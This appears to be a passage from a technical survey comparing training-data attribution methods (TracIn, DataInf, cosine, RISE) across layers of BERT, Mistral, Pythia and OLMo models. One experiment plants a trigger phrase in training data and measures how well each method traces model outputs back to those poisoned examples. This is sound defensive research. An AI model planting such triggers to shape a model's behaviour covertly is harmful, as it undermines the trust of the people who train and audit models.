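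$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z, q) = \sum_{w \,\in\, z \,\cap\, q} \nabla_{E_w} L(z) \cdot \nabla_{E_w} L(q)$$

where $E_w$ is the row for word $w$. Two texts typically share fewer than five words, so the sum is short. A cheaper variant keeps only the ten word positions with the largest gradients in each text, which also stops common words from adding up to a large score through repetition.

The embedding score is still slower to compute than a last-layer score. It needs a backward pass through the whole network, and comparing two examples takes longer. On a small convolutional text classifier with 3.2 million embedding weights and 440 last-layer weights, Yeh and colleagues measured 0.0004 seconds per pair for the embeddings and 0.000008 for the last layer. At those speeds, comparing one query with 50,000 training examples would take 20 seconds with the embeddings and 0.4 seconds with the last layer.

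The sum over shared words takes context into account, unlike a keyword search. The gradient for an embedding row is propagated back through every layer above it, so it reflects how the model used the word in that sentence. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In four examples, the word "not" matters about equally to the prediction. The gradient product for "not" is 0.34 between two examples that use it to express dislike and have the same label. It falls to −0.12 when the second example has the opposite label, and to −0.05 when "not" is part of the phrase "not only".

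The score also splits into contributions from single words, which would help an auditor see why two texts match. One training comment that contains both "lazy" and "end" scored −9.2 for a test comment that calls someone lazy, with −7.6 of that coming from "lazy". The same training comment scored −3.45 for a test comment about ending one's life, with −3.12 coming from "end".

Two texts with no words in common can still get a nonzero score, because BERT adds a marker to the start and end of every input. These markers also have embeddings, whose gradients depend on the rest of the sentence. In one MNLI illustration, the markers contributed 1.15 to the score between two examples with similar meanings but no shared words (one about an annoying person the speaker dislikes, the other about reading being boring and unloved). They contributed −0.05 to the score between the first example and one about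 learning music. These hand-picked examples show only that the markers' contribution can reflect similarity in meaning.

### Deletion tests on BERT

The main experiments used leave-k-out tests on fine-tuned BERT models. For the toxicity task, Yeh and colleagues trained a small BERT on 50,000 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and chose 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic comments as queries. For each query, they removed the training examples that each method scored as most supportive of the correct label, first 10, then 20, and so on up to 100. They retrained the model ten times at each setting and averaged the change in its output for that label. If the scores are good, the output should fall. They also removed the examples scored as most opposed to the correct label, which should make the output rise.

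The AG News test used the same design with 100 queries. The MNLI test instead used BERT-base and the full dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs, with 30 queries, between 20 and 5,000 removals, and the ten-word variant of the embedding score. A repeat of the toxicity test used RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT.

By the paper's count, these tests required 48,000 fine-tuning runs, covering 40 queries, six methods, ten removal sizes, two directions and ten repetitions. MNLI required another 19,800 runs of about 320 minutes each on Google's TPU chips, or roughly 105,000 chip-hours, which is why it was tested on only 30 queries.

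The table shows the average change in output after removing supporting examples, where a larger fall is better. The word-overlap column is a control. It keeps the residuals of TracIn-Last but replaces hidden-state similarity with TF-IDF, a count of shared words that gives rare words more weight.

| Model and data | Influence function, last layer | TracIn, last layer | Word overlap with residuals | TracIn, word embeddings |
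|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small BERT, toxicity | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| Small BERT, AG News | −0.018 | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | not run | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | −0.011 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.030 |

On toxicity and AG News, deletions based on the embeddings had nearly eight times the effect of deletions based on TracIn-Last. The bootstrapped standard deviations of these figures are all below 0.01, so retraining noise cannot explain the gap. On MNLI, the last layer's effect of +0.006 is indistinguishable from zero, given its standard deviation of 0.017. Removing 60 examples chosen using the embeddings affected the MNLI queries more than removing 5,000 chosen using the last layer.

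Removing opposing examples also raised the output more with the embeddings than with TracIn-Last. The increases were 0.149 versus 0.023 on toxicity, 0.130 versus 0.028 on AG News, and 0.169 versus 0.026 on MNLI.

The RoBERTa result points in the same direction as the others but is much weaker and adds little to them. Yeh and colleagues describe the embedding score as significantly better, but the gap is 0.031 with standard deviations of about 0.015, and the gap to the last-layer influence function is even smaller.

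Yeh and colleagues took 40 toxicity comments that a BERT model had narrowly misclassified, removed the 50 training examples scored as most opposed to the right answer, and retrained. This fixed the mistake 73% of the time when the embedding score chose the examples, and 33% of the time when a last-layer influence function did. Retraining without removing anything fixed 30%, because these were borderline cases, so the last-layer influence function added little.

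### How much of the gain is word overlap

The word-overlap control beat both last-layer methods by a wide margin on toxicity and AG News. It differs from TracIn-Last only in how it measures the similarity of two texts, so this result is good evidence that the last hidden states measured similarity poorly on those tasks. It also suggests that much of the embedding score's advantage there comes from shared words. On MNLI, word overlap was useless and the embedding score did best, so shared words cannot be the whole explanation. A single "not" can reverse the right answer in MNLI, and the gradients depend on how a sentence uses the word.

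Another control used only the embeddings of the start and end markers, which are in the first layer but, like the head, are shared by every example. On AG News the markers alone gave −0.017, about as poor as the last layer, and on toxicity the output moved the wrong way, by +0.016. This fits the cancellation argument better than the layer-by-layer comparison does, because the sharing differs while the depth stays the same. But it fits a simpler explanation equally well, that the markers leave out the informative keywords.

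Training examples that teach the same behaviour in different words are harder for an auditor to find. Yeh and colleagues tested this case by restricting each method to the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap with the query. No method worked when they fine-tuned the model normally. Removing the comments a method identified as supporting the prediction changed the output by +0.002 with the embedding score and +0.001 with TracIn-Last.

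When the test was repeated with the embeddings frozen during training, the embedding score gave −0.018 and TracIn-Last −0.006. Leaving the markers and other common tokens out of the embedding score removed the effect, which supports the idea that these tokens carry information between texts without shared keywords. However, the effect is small and depends on an unusual training setup. It also came from gradients for a layer that training never changed, so the embedding gradients must have stood in for changes in the layers above.

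Some of the top-ranked examples also seem to match the query on a shared word more than on its subject. For an MNLI query about whether other places had banned diving, the top supporting example was about banning cigarettes in prison, and the word "banned" contributed most.

### Why the last-layer rankings were poor

TracIn-Last returned nearly the same training examples for different queries. Yeh and colleagues found that the top supporting example for a toxicity query was usually unrelated to it in content. One such example was among the 20 strongest supporters or the 20 strongest opponents for 39 of 40 queries.

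The algebra of the head explains how this can happen with two classes. If the model gives probability $a$ to the wrong label, the residual is $(-a, a)$ or $(a, -a)$, depending on which label is right. For a training example and a query with wrong-label probabilities $a$ and $a'$, the last-layer score is

$$(r \cdot r')(h \cdot h') = \pm\, 2\,a\,a'\,(h \cdot h')$$

For a given query, $a'$ is the same for every training example. If the hidden states within each class are also similar, the ranking depends mostly on $a$, which measures how badly the model fits the training example and doesn't depend on the query. The same poorly fitted comments then rank highest for every query.

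The measured rankings are consistent with this. On average, 49 of the top 100 examples under TracIn-Last were also among the 100 with the largest training residuals, but only 22 were among the 100 with the most similar hidden states. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a classifier's last hidden state keeps information about the answer and discards much of the input. This explanation is compatible with the cancellation argument, since similar hidden states across examples also produce gradients that overlap and oppose each other. The word-overlap control more directly supports the explanation that the last hidden state loses information about the input.

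### Which models the comparison covers

Yeh and colleagues limit their claim to models that output a single classification and whose layers all change in training, which excludes fine-tuning the head alone. They also exclude text generation, which they did not test, and say that a generative model's last hidden state may discard less of the input. That is plausible, because a generative model has far more possible outputs than a toxicity classifier. The failure of last-layer scores on BERT classifiers is therefore weak evidence about how well they work for a chat model's replies.

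The comparison is also less general than it looks because the BERT model is so small. Yeh and colleagues link to Google's *bert_uncased_L-2_H-128_A-2*, which has two layers and hidden states of 128 entries. Hugging Face's *bert tiny* page lists about 4.4 million weights and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens for a model of this shape. The embedding table therefore has 30,522 × 128, or about 3.9 million, entries, almost nine-tenths of the model's weights. Not counting biases, the last layer has only 256 weights for the two-class toxicity task and 512 for the four-class AG News task. So on both tasks, the embedding score used most of the network's weights, and the last-layer score used fewer than two in ten thousand.

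BERT-base is a better test because its embeddings are only about a fifth of its weights. The BERT experiments show that the embeddings were a far better choice than the last layer for these classifiers. But none of the experiments included a score computed from all layers, so they don't show how much accuracy an auditor would lose by using the embeddings instead of the full gradient.

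## Mislabelled examples in models up to 7 billion parameters

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra extended the comparison of layers to larger models and to scores computed from all layers. They tested RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters, 24 attention layers), Llama-3.2 1B (16 layers), Qwen-2.5 1.5B (28 layers) and Mistral 7B (32 layers). They planted wrong labels in the training data, removed the examples with the lowest attribution scores, retrained the model and measured whether it became more accurate.

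### Planting and removing wrong labels

The data came from eight tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). Vitel and Chhabra reduced every task to two labels, took up to 4,500 training examples per task and flipped the labels of a random 20%.

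They fine-tuned each model on this noisy data for ten epochs. Training changed a classification head and small LoRA matrices on the query and value projections of every attention layer. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, they scored every training example, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, and fine-tuned again from the original starting point. They recorded the retrained model's best accuracy on 500 test examples and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

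The query is the average loss on 500 validation examples with unflipped labels. A low score means that training on the example should raise this loss, so the lowest-scoring examples are suspected of being mislabelled. One baseline removed a random 30% of the data. Another removed all the flipped examples plus enough clean ones to reach 30%, which gives a rough upper limit.

Vitel and Chhabra computed separate scores from the word embeddings, from four equal groups of attention layers, and from the classification head. RoBERTa's head contains an extra dense layer, so its head score covers more than the final weight matrix. The embedding scores came from gradients of weights that were frozen during training. The experiment is therefore an imperfect check on the earlier BERT result, because Yeh and colleagues limited that result to models whose layers all change.

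### TracIn, cosine and DataInf

The experiment compared TracIn at a single checkpoint with two other scores, cosine and DataInf. The cosine score divides the dot product of two gradients by their lengths:

$$\cos(z, q) = \frac{\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(q)}{\lVert \nabla L(z) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla L(q) \rVert}$$

A training example therefore can't get a large cosine score just because the model fits it badly and its gradient is long.

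DataInf is an influence function with a shortcut for inverting the curvature matrix. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, designed it for models fine-tuned with LoRA. They start from a common substitute for each layer's curvature, the average of $g_i g_i^{\top}$ over the $n$ training gradients $g_i$, plus a small constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal. Inverting this matrix is slow for a large layer. DataInf inverts each example's term separately and averages the inverses:

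$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

Each inverse on the right has a simple formula, and the score for one layer becomes

$$\text{DataInf}(z,q) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\,g_q \cdot g_z - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(g_q \cdot g_i)(g_i \cdot g_z)}{\lambda + \lVert g_i \rVert^2}\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary dot product, and the second corrects for the other training examples. If many of them have gradients that point the same way as both $g_z$ and $g_q$, the correction is large and the score of $z$ falls.

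Swapping the inverse and the average introduces an error. For a single weight with two training gradients of 1 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the correct inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17, but the average of the two inverses is 0.3. This error scales every score equally when there is only one weight, but with many weights it differs by direction and can change the ranking. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA's small matrices.

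On MRPC, a paraphrase task, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those from the calculation without the shortcut, compared with 0.50 for the plain dot product. DataInf scored 4,500 examples on QQP in 13 seconds, while the full calculation took more than three hours. The correlations measure agreement with an influence formula, not with the results of retraining.

### Which layers gave useful scores

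The classification head usually did worst when Vitel and Chhabra averaged scores over the validation examples, the standard procedure. They compared layer groups by win rate, how often one group gave higher accuracy than another on the same task and seed. The head had the lowest or joint-lowest win rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method. The exception was DataInf on RoBERTa, where the first half of the attention layers did worse.

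The best layers varied by model. In RoBERTa, DataInf and cosine worked best on the later attention layers, while TracIn worked best on the embeddings. In the three larger models, the best scores usually came from early or middle attention layers. For Mistral, averaging the published accuracies over the eight tasks gives the following results, in percent.

| Source of the gradients | TracIn | DataInf | Cosine |
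|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | not run | 74.0 |
| Attention layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| Attention layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Attention layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| Attention layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 69.8 | 65.9 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 73.6 | 72.4 |

Random removal gave 73.6%, and removing all the flipped examples, which is the upper limit, gave 81.9%. Using head scores to choose which data to delete was worse than deleting at random. The best entry in the table achieved only a quarter of the gain over random removal that the upper limit did.

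Vitel and Chhabra report a gap of 10 to 15% between the best and worst layers on Mistral. The averages above differ by only 5 to 9 percentage points because the effect varies widely across tasks. On SST-2, cosine scores from layers 8–15 led to 88.9% accuracy, while those from the head led to 57.2%. On MRPC, the choice of layer made almost no difference.

TracIn over all layers did no better than TracIn on the head, probably because it sums the layers' dot products, so the layers with the largest gradient norms dominate the total. A full-gradient score can therefore rank the data as badly as a last-layer score, even though it takes far more compute.

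Large residuals cannot fully explain why the head does poorly. On BERT, last-layer TracIn tended to pick the examples the model fitted worst, which have large residuals. Cosine removes the size of the residual. For a two-class head with a single weight matrix, it reduces to the cosine similarity of the hidden states, with a plus sign if the labels match and a minus sign if they differ. The head was still the worst source on Mistral. This result fits the suggestion by Yeh and colleagues that the last hidden state has discarded much of the input.

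No layer or method beat random removal on Llama with averaging. Average accuracy was 76.3% with random removal and 68.9% with head-based TracIn. The flipped examples clustered at both ends of the score range, so many of them looked like the most helpful data. Vitel and Chhabra suspect the cause is that Llama has fewer layers, but they tested only one model that shallow.

### Cancellation does not predict accuracy

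Yeh and colleagues had explained the last layer's weakness by cancellation, in which opposing updates leave a weight almost where it started. Vitel and Chhabra compared each layer group's cancellation ratio with accuracy after retraining, but computed the ratio at one checkpoint instead of over the whole training run. The rank correlations ranged from −0.3 to 0.3, and on Mistral they were all between 0 and 0.1.

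The Llama result is clear evidence against the explanation. Cancellation was much weaker in Llama's classification head (a ratio of 3.1) than in its first group of attention layers (8.4), yet the head's scores were far less useful.

Vitel and Chhabra also prove that including a weight with extreme cancellation can make a score better at separating two examples. This is possible because cancellation depends on the sum of the examples' gradients, while separation depends on their difference. Suppose a mislabelled example has gradients of −0.5 and −2 on two weights, and a clean example has 1 and 2. The cancellation ratio is 3 on the first weight and infinite on the second, where the gradients cancel exactly. For a validation example with a gradient of 1 on both weights, TracIn on the first weight alone gives the mislabelled example −0.5 and the clean one 1, a gap of 1.5. Using both weights gives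 scores of −2.5 and 3, a gap of 5.5.

The theorem proves only that such a validation example exists. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that in other cases the extra weight narrows the gap. Their measure of the gap also ignores its sign. If the validation example's gradients are 1 and −1, the two scores become 1.5 and −1. The gap of 2.5 is still wider than with one weight, but the mislabelled example now looks like the better one. The theorem therefore shows that leaving out weights with high cancellation isn't always best, but it doesn't show that including them usually helps.

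### Averaging, ranking and voting

With 500 validation examples, each training example gets 500 scores per layer, and the method of combining them turned out to matter as much as the layer. Averaging lets one very large score outweigh many small ones. Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives:

- **Rank:** each validation example orders the training examples from lowest to highest score, and the method adds up the positions.
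- **Vote:** each validation example gives $k$ votes to the lowest-scoring training example, $k-1$ to the next, and so on down to zero. The examples with the most votes are removed.

Suppose there are five training examples, of which E is mislabelled, and three validation examples. Positions start at 0 for the lowest score, and $k$ is 2.

| Training example | Three scores | Average | Sum of positions | Votes |
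|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, −1 | 1.00 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 | 10 | 0 |
| D | −1, −1, 0 | −0.67 | 3 | 3 |
| E | −2, −2, 9 | 1.67 | 4 | 4 |

With averaging, E appears to be the second most helpful example because of its single score of 9. Ranking replaces that score with a position, but E's top position for the third validation example still counts in its favour, so D is removed first. With voting, a high score adds no votes, so E is removed first. In the main experiments, $k$ was the number of examples to be removed.

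On Mistral, voting made a large difference to TracIn. The table again shows the average accuracy over the eight tasks, in percent.

| Source of the gradients | Averaging | Ranking | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 73.3 | 78.3 |

The head with TracIn rose from rank 12 to rank 1 in the overall comparison, tied with ten other configurations. Its win rate was 0.75, compared with 0.84 for the best configuration, DataInf on layers 0–7. But under voting the head came within a percentage point of the early attention layers, so much of its weakness on Mistral came from how the scores were combined rather than from information missing in its gradients.

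Rank and vote also exclude validation examples that the model misclassified, which could have produced some of the gain. This filter is probably not the main cause, since rank also uses it and barely improved the head's results.

The algebra of a two-class head suggests a better explanation. As on BERT, TracIn scores from such a head are largest in magnitude for training examples that the model fits badly, which often include mislabelled ones. If the hidden states are similar, a mislabelled example gets large positive scores from validation examples that share its wrong label and large negative scores from the others. Averaging the scores or summing positions makes these offset each other. Voting counts only the lowest scores, where the mislabelled example stands out. The cosine score ignores how badly the model fits an example. Consistent with this explanation, the cosine head stayed in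 the bottom rank on Mistral even with voting.

If this explanation is right, voting on the head mostly finds examples that the model fits badly. That works for flipped labels, but the training loss alone would provide much of the same information. Voting would also be of little use for identifying which examples caused a particular reply.

Voting also made cosine scores worse in most of Mistral's attention layers. On Llama, the TracIn head stayed at rank 9 after voting and still did worse than random removal. An auditor with one query and one layer would gain nothing from voting, because a single voter doesn't change which examples score lowest. Voting might help when the query combines many sampled replies, but Vitel and Chhabra did not test that.

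The combination of layers and voting could also affect other results. In a 2025 evaluation by Zhe Li and colleagues, DataInf did poorly at finding harmful data, but Vitel and Chhabra point out that this evaluation averaged over all layers.

### Predicting accuracy without retraining

Retraining for every layer, method and seed takes a lot of compute, so Vitel and Chhabra looked for a measure that needs less. Their noise detection rate is the share of flipped examples that are among the removed 30%. Of 4,500 training examples, 900 have flipped labels and 1,350 are removed. A method that removes 540 of the flipped examples has a rate of 60%, while random removal would remove about 270, or 30%.

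Under averaging, the rate had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 with accuracy after retraining. Under voting, the correlations on Mistral rose to 0.8 or 0.9 for TracIn and DataInf but were only 0.4 for cosine. On Llama, they were 0.5 to 0.6 for TracIn and DataInf and 0.2 for cosine. The rate is thus a reasonable way to discard poor configurations, but choosing between two close ones still requires retraining. One reason may be that accuracy also depends on which clean examples are lost, which the rate does not measure.

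Detection of flipped labels was best with scores from LoRA's $B$ matrix on the value projection, usually in the middle attention layers of the larger models and in later layers of RoBERTa. For Llama, Vitel and Chhabra retrained using only this matrix from layers 8 and 9. Cosine with voting got an average rank of 6.8 to 6.9, slightly better than 9.4 for random removal. The standard deviations were between 4 and 6 ranks, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Choosing those layers also required knowing which labels were wrong, which an auditor of real data would not know.

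A high detection rate does not prove that a method's attributions are accurate either. Kwon and colleagues found that DataInf sometimes detected flipped labels better than the influence calculation it approximates. They note that correctly labelled but ambiguous examples can also have a large influence. A method that flags only wrong labels would miss these examples.

### Generated text and instruction data

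Vitel and Chhabra used only classification in their retraining tests, but they also ran a retrieval test on models that generate text. The data contained sentence transformations and maths problems, each divided into ten categories. A method did well if it ranked training examples from the test example's category highest. On Qwen and Mistral, the early layers did poorly, the last attention layers usually did worse than those before them, and the best results generally came from layers 20 to 24. This supports avoiding both ends of the network, but it does not identify one best region, since Mistral's first eight layers had been among its best sources for finding flipped labels. The retrieval test also did not use retraining to check what caused the outputs.

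An experiment on instruction data gives some independent support for the middle layers. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, selected 5% of a large pool of instruction examples and fine-tuned models on them. Their method selects a layer whose gradients are large and change little when the wording or formatting of a validation example changes. It selected layers 12 to 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and 18 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

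Selecting data with that one layer's gradients gave LLaMA an average score of 47.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for LESS, which uses gradients from all layers, and 45.7% for random selection. For Qwen3, the scores were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4%. The differences from LESS are small, and each score is an average of only three runs. But averaging the similarity scores of up to five layers improved on a single layer by at most 0.22 percentage points, so one well-chosen layer provided most of the useful information for this task.

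Gu and colleagues also found that small changes to a query's wording can greatly change the ranking. They selected data with five versions of the same validation examples and measured the overlap between each pair of selections, meaning the examples in both as a percentage of those in either. On LLaMA, the average overlap was 48% for LESS and 56% for the single middle layer. On one benchmark, the overlap for LESS was only 23%. An auditor who rewords a query could therefore get a very different list of suspect examples, and could test for this without retraining.

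None of these experiments settles how well the output head of a chat model works for attribution. The heads that Vitel and Chhabra tested by retraining had only two classes. Ran and colleagues found that on ordinary web text the gradients were concentrated in the language-model head, with each internal layer contributing only a few percent. A score computed from the head alone therefore has more gradient to draw on than in a two-class task, but this does not guarantee better attribution, since on Mistral the layers that dominated the all-layer TracIn score seem to have been the less useful ones.

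## Output-head attribution in language models up to 32 billion parameters

Ran and colleagues make the most developed case for last-layer scores on language models. Their method, RISE, is built on the outer-product form of the head gradient and needs only forward passes. They ran it on two open model families, Pythia (14 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and OLMo (1 to 32 billion), and justified restricting it to the head with three measurements near a model's output.

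### How much of the gradient is in the head

The first measurement is gradient energy, the squared length of one layer's gradient as a share of the squared length of the whole gradient. On web text, the output head of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model had 27.8 times the energy of an average internal layer. Fine-tuning on three datasets barely changed the energy profiles of the models tested.

The ratio sounds more decisive than it is, because a deep model has many internal layers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical paper on the model, gives 64 layers for the 32-billion version. If an average layer has one unit of energy, the internal layers have 64 units together and the head has 27.8, so the head's share is

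$$\frac{27.8}{27.8 + 64} \approx 0.30$$

The true share is slightly lower, since the input embeddings have some energy too. Ran and colleagues also use 0.3 as a typical figure for large models, so a last-layer score ignores the weights that hold about 70% of the energy.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the ratio that grows with the number of layers, assuming that the error signal shrinks on average as it travels back through the network. Under that assumption, the internal layers' total energy stays below a fixed limit however deep the model is, so the average per layer falls as layers are added. The ratio can therefore rise even if the head's share of the energy does not. A head with 30% of the energy would have a ratio of about 14 in a 32-layer model and about 27 in a 64-layer model.

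High energy also does not guarantee that the head ranks examples as the full gradient would, as Ran and colleagues acknowledge. If the head has 30% of the energy in each of two gradients, their overall cosine is 0.3 times the cosine of the head parts plus 0.7 times the cosine of the rest. If a training example and the query then have a cosine of 0.5 in the head and −0.3 in the other layers, their overall cosine is 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06, so the head alone gives the wrong sign.

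Energy also does not measure causal effect. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) suggests one reason why the energy might peak at the head. The head compresses an error signal with one entry per vocabulary token into one with only as many entries as the hidden state. The paper measured a loss of 95–99% of the gradient's norm at this step and argues that this harms training. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) tested the claim by removing further directions from the signal sent to the earlier layers, leaving the predictions and the head's own update unchanged. These experiments did not establish that the compression is harmful. Murugan also points out that the part of the signal that doesn't reach the hidden state still trains the head.

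The peak may therefore reflect this compression more than where a model learns a behaviour. Gradient size is also a poor guide to how far the weights move, because common optimisers such as Adam scale down the steps of weights whose recent gradients were large.

### Hidden states and residuals

The second measurement concerns the factor $h \cdot h'$ in the last-layer score, which is useful only if hidden states differ enough between examples. Ran and colleagues sampled 1,000 token positions and computed the variance of the cosine similarities between all pairs of hidden states. The variance fell in the middle layers and rose again near the last layer. This is more encouraging for last-layer scores than the result for BERT classifiers, whose final hidden states seemed to have lost much of the information about the input. But variance is a weak guide to retrieval. When they searched for training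 examples using hidden-state similarity alone, layer 1 worked best in both Pythia-1B and Pythia-2.8B.

The third finding is that a few tokens account for nearly all of the residual's squared length. The 128 most probable tokens plus the correct one make up about 0.24% of the vocabulary and 85.6% of the predicted probability, but 99.6% of the squared length. Their share of the squared length is higher because squaring shrinks small residuals proportionally more than large ones. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.4, one rival has 0.2, and 400 other tokens have 0.001 each. The squared residuals are 0.36 for the correct token, 0.04 for the rival, and 0.0004 in total for the other 400. Those 400 tokens have 40% of the probability but only 0.1% of the squared length, so dropping them hardly changes a dot product.

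### Two channels and a sketch

RISE combines two scores. The lexical channel uses the head gradient $r h^{\top}$, with the residual cut down to the most probable tokens. In this channel, an error on "cat" and an error on "kitten" have nothing in common, because the two words have separate entries in $r$. The semantic channel replaces $r$ with

$$g = U^{\top} r = \sum_j p_j u_j - u_y$$

where $u_j$ is the head's row for token $j$ and $y$ is the correct token. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar rows, so errors on them produce similar vectors $g$.

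Ran and colleagues illustrate this with the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket." The lexical channel ranked two texts about cat and blanket advertising above a paraphrase about a feline dozing on a coverlet. The semantic channel ranked the paraphrase above both.

The semantic channel measures similarity in the gradient of a hypothetical layer, not in the gradient of the head itself. The vector $g$ is the error signal that the head passes back to the last hidden state. If the model had an extra square matrix $M$ just below the head, so that $z = UMh$, and $M$ started as the identity, the gradient of $M$ would be exactly $g h^{\top}$.

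RISE also scales the compressed vectors at every token position to length 1, so a token the model predicts almost perfectly counts as much as one it gets badly wrong. This may keep poorly fitted examples from dominating the rankings, as they did with BERT, but it is another way RISE differs from the plain head gradient.

A technique called CountSketch does the compression. It assigns each entry of a vector to one of a fixed number of buckets at random, gives it a random sign $s$, and adds up each bucket. If entries 1 and 2 of the vectors $a$ and $b$ land in the same bucket, that bucket contributes

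$$(s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2)(s_1 b_1 + s_2 b_2) = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + s_1 s_2 (a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1)$$

The last term is as likely to be added as subtracted, so the dot product is correct on average. More buckets reduce the noise. For Pythia-1B, RISE used 128 buckets each for $r$ and $g$, and 24 for $h$. Together, the two outer products have 6,144 numbers per example, compared with 103 million for the full head gradient. An index of 5,000 examples took about 61 megabytes instead of 959 gigabytes, and was built in 44 seconds.

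On the 32-billion-parameter model, the output-head index took four to five minutes to build and occupied 6 to 42 megabytes. RapidIn, which compresses the gradients of the whole model, ran out of memory at that size. But TrackStar, the all-layer method of Chang and colleagues, needed 1.1 gigabytes and 11 minutes, so an auditor of a model this large doesn't have to rely on the head alone.

Ran and colleagues prove that, for an index of fixed size, sketching adds less noise to a head-only score than to a full-gradient score. If the head's share of the energy is $\gamma$, the variance falls by a factor of roughly $1/\gamma^2$, or about 11 for a share of 0.3. The proof covers the noise that sketching adds, not how closely the head-only score approximates the full dot product. For a share of 1%, the formula gives a 10,000-fold reduction, but the score leaves out 99% of the energy. Ran and colleagues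 list this omission as a separate bias that sketching cannot remove. The proof also covers only the version without scaling to length 1, which is not the version they ran.

### Retrieval among 5,000 examples

The main experiments are retrieval tests with 100 queries and a pool of 5,000 examples per task:

- **Planted trigger:** 438 examples contain the phrase "howdy!", and every query is a model output that contains it.
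- **Finance and medicine:** 500 medical questions and answers are mixed with financial ones, and the queries are medical.
- **Low-quality text:** 500 well-structured texts are mixed with junk such as short fragments and pages full of links, and the aim is to find the good texts.

Each task has two versions, one with scores from a model fine-tuned on the pool and one with scores from the pretrained model, which has not trained on the pool. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all relevant examples rank above all others. Ran and colleagues compute it only on the highest- and lowest-ranked examples, at most 100 from each end, so relevant examples ranked in the middle do not lower it.

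The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B, averaged over both versions. The last two rows are for an off-the-shelf text-embedding model and BM25, neither of which uses Pythia. Their figures are averages of the published results at the same cut-offs.

| Method | Planted trigger | Finance and medicine | Low-quality text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.998 | 0.909 | 0.830 | 0.912 |
| RapidIn | 0.475 | 0.881 | 0.854 | 0.737 |
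| TrackStar | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 | 0.732 |
| Text embeddings | 0.349 | 0.968 | 0.590 | 0.636 |
| BM25 | 0.270 | 0.921 | 0.518 | 0.570 |

RISE had the best average by a wide margin but came first only on the planted-trigger task. RapidIn was better at separating good text from junk, and TrackStar was better on the finance and medicine task. Text embeddings beat every attribution method on that last task, which suggests that it mostly tests whether a method can identify a text's subject.

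The trigger result is impressive because RISE was given no information about which words in the query mattered. But RISE scored 0.996 with the pretrained model and 0.999 with the fine-tuned one, so it found the trigger examples almost equally well whether or not the model had trained on them. RapidIn, by contrast, scored 0.10 before fine-tuning and about 0.85 after. RISE is therefore useful for screening data before training, but a high score for an example is not evidence that the example caused the behaviour.

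RISE's lead over TrackStar may partly reflect a weak baseline. The TrackStar figures match a version without its length normalisation and curvature correction, though adding both made it worse in these tests. In a separate fact-retrieval test on Pythia-1B, TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.363 with 20,000 candidates to 0.013 with a million, while RISE's fell from 0.437 to 0.235. TrackStar had reached 0.37 in Chang and colleagues' own test, which used a larger model and more candidates.

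On Pythia-1B, RISE's additions to the plain head gradient raised the top-five score on the trigger from 0.679 to 0.996, but lowered it from 1.000 to 0.989 on finance and medicine and from 1.000 to 0.847 on low-quality text. The plain gradient was also sketched in this comparison.

A smaller test on Pythia-14M, with 500 candidates, measured the effect of each step separately. The exact head gradient scored 0.844 on the trigger, and keeping only the most probable tokens raised this to 0.932. Sketching then lowered it to 0.738, and the complete method with the semantic channel reached 0.969. The semantic channel seems to make up for information lost in sketching, at least in a very small model.

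Retrieval became much harder in a larger pool. Ran and colleagues added a million web documents to the trigger data, so that 464 of about a million documents contained "howdy!". With the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model, RISE had a precision of 5.9% in the top ten, compared with 3.0% for BM25. RISE's precision was more than 100 times the rate expected by chance, but a typical list of ten would contain one relevant document or none. In the top 100, BM25 did better, with a precision of 5.2% compared with 3.4% for RISE. The sketch had only 352 numbers per document, so a larger index might do better.

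### Training on the selected data

Ran and colleagues also checked whether the data RISE selects is useful for training. They used the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to rank 50,000 texts, of which 10% were good and the rest junk, and continued training Pythia-1B on the top 5,000. 87.6% of the texts RISE selected were good, compared with 65.1% for TrackStar and 63.8% for BM25. Perplexity on other good texts fell from 36.7 to 2.3 with RISE's selection, 6.6 with TrackStar's and 7.5 with BM25's.

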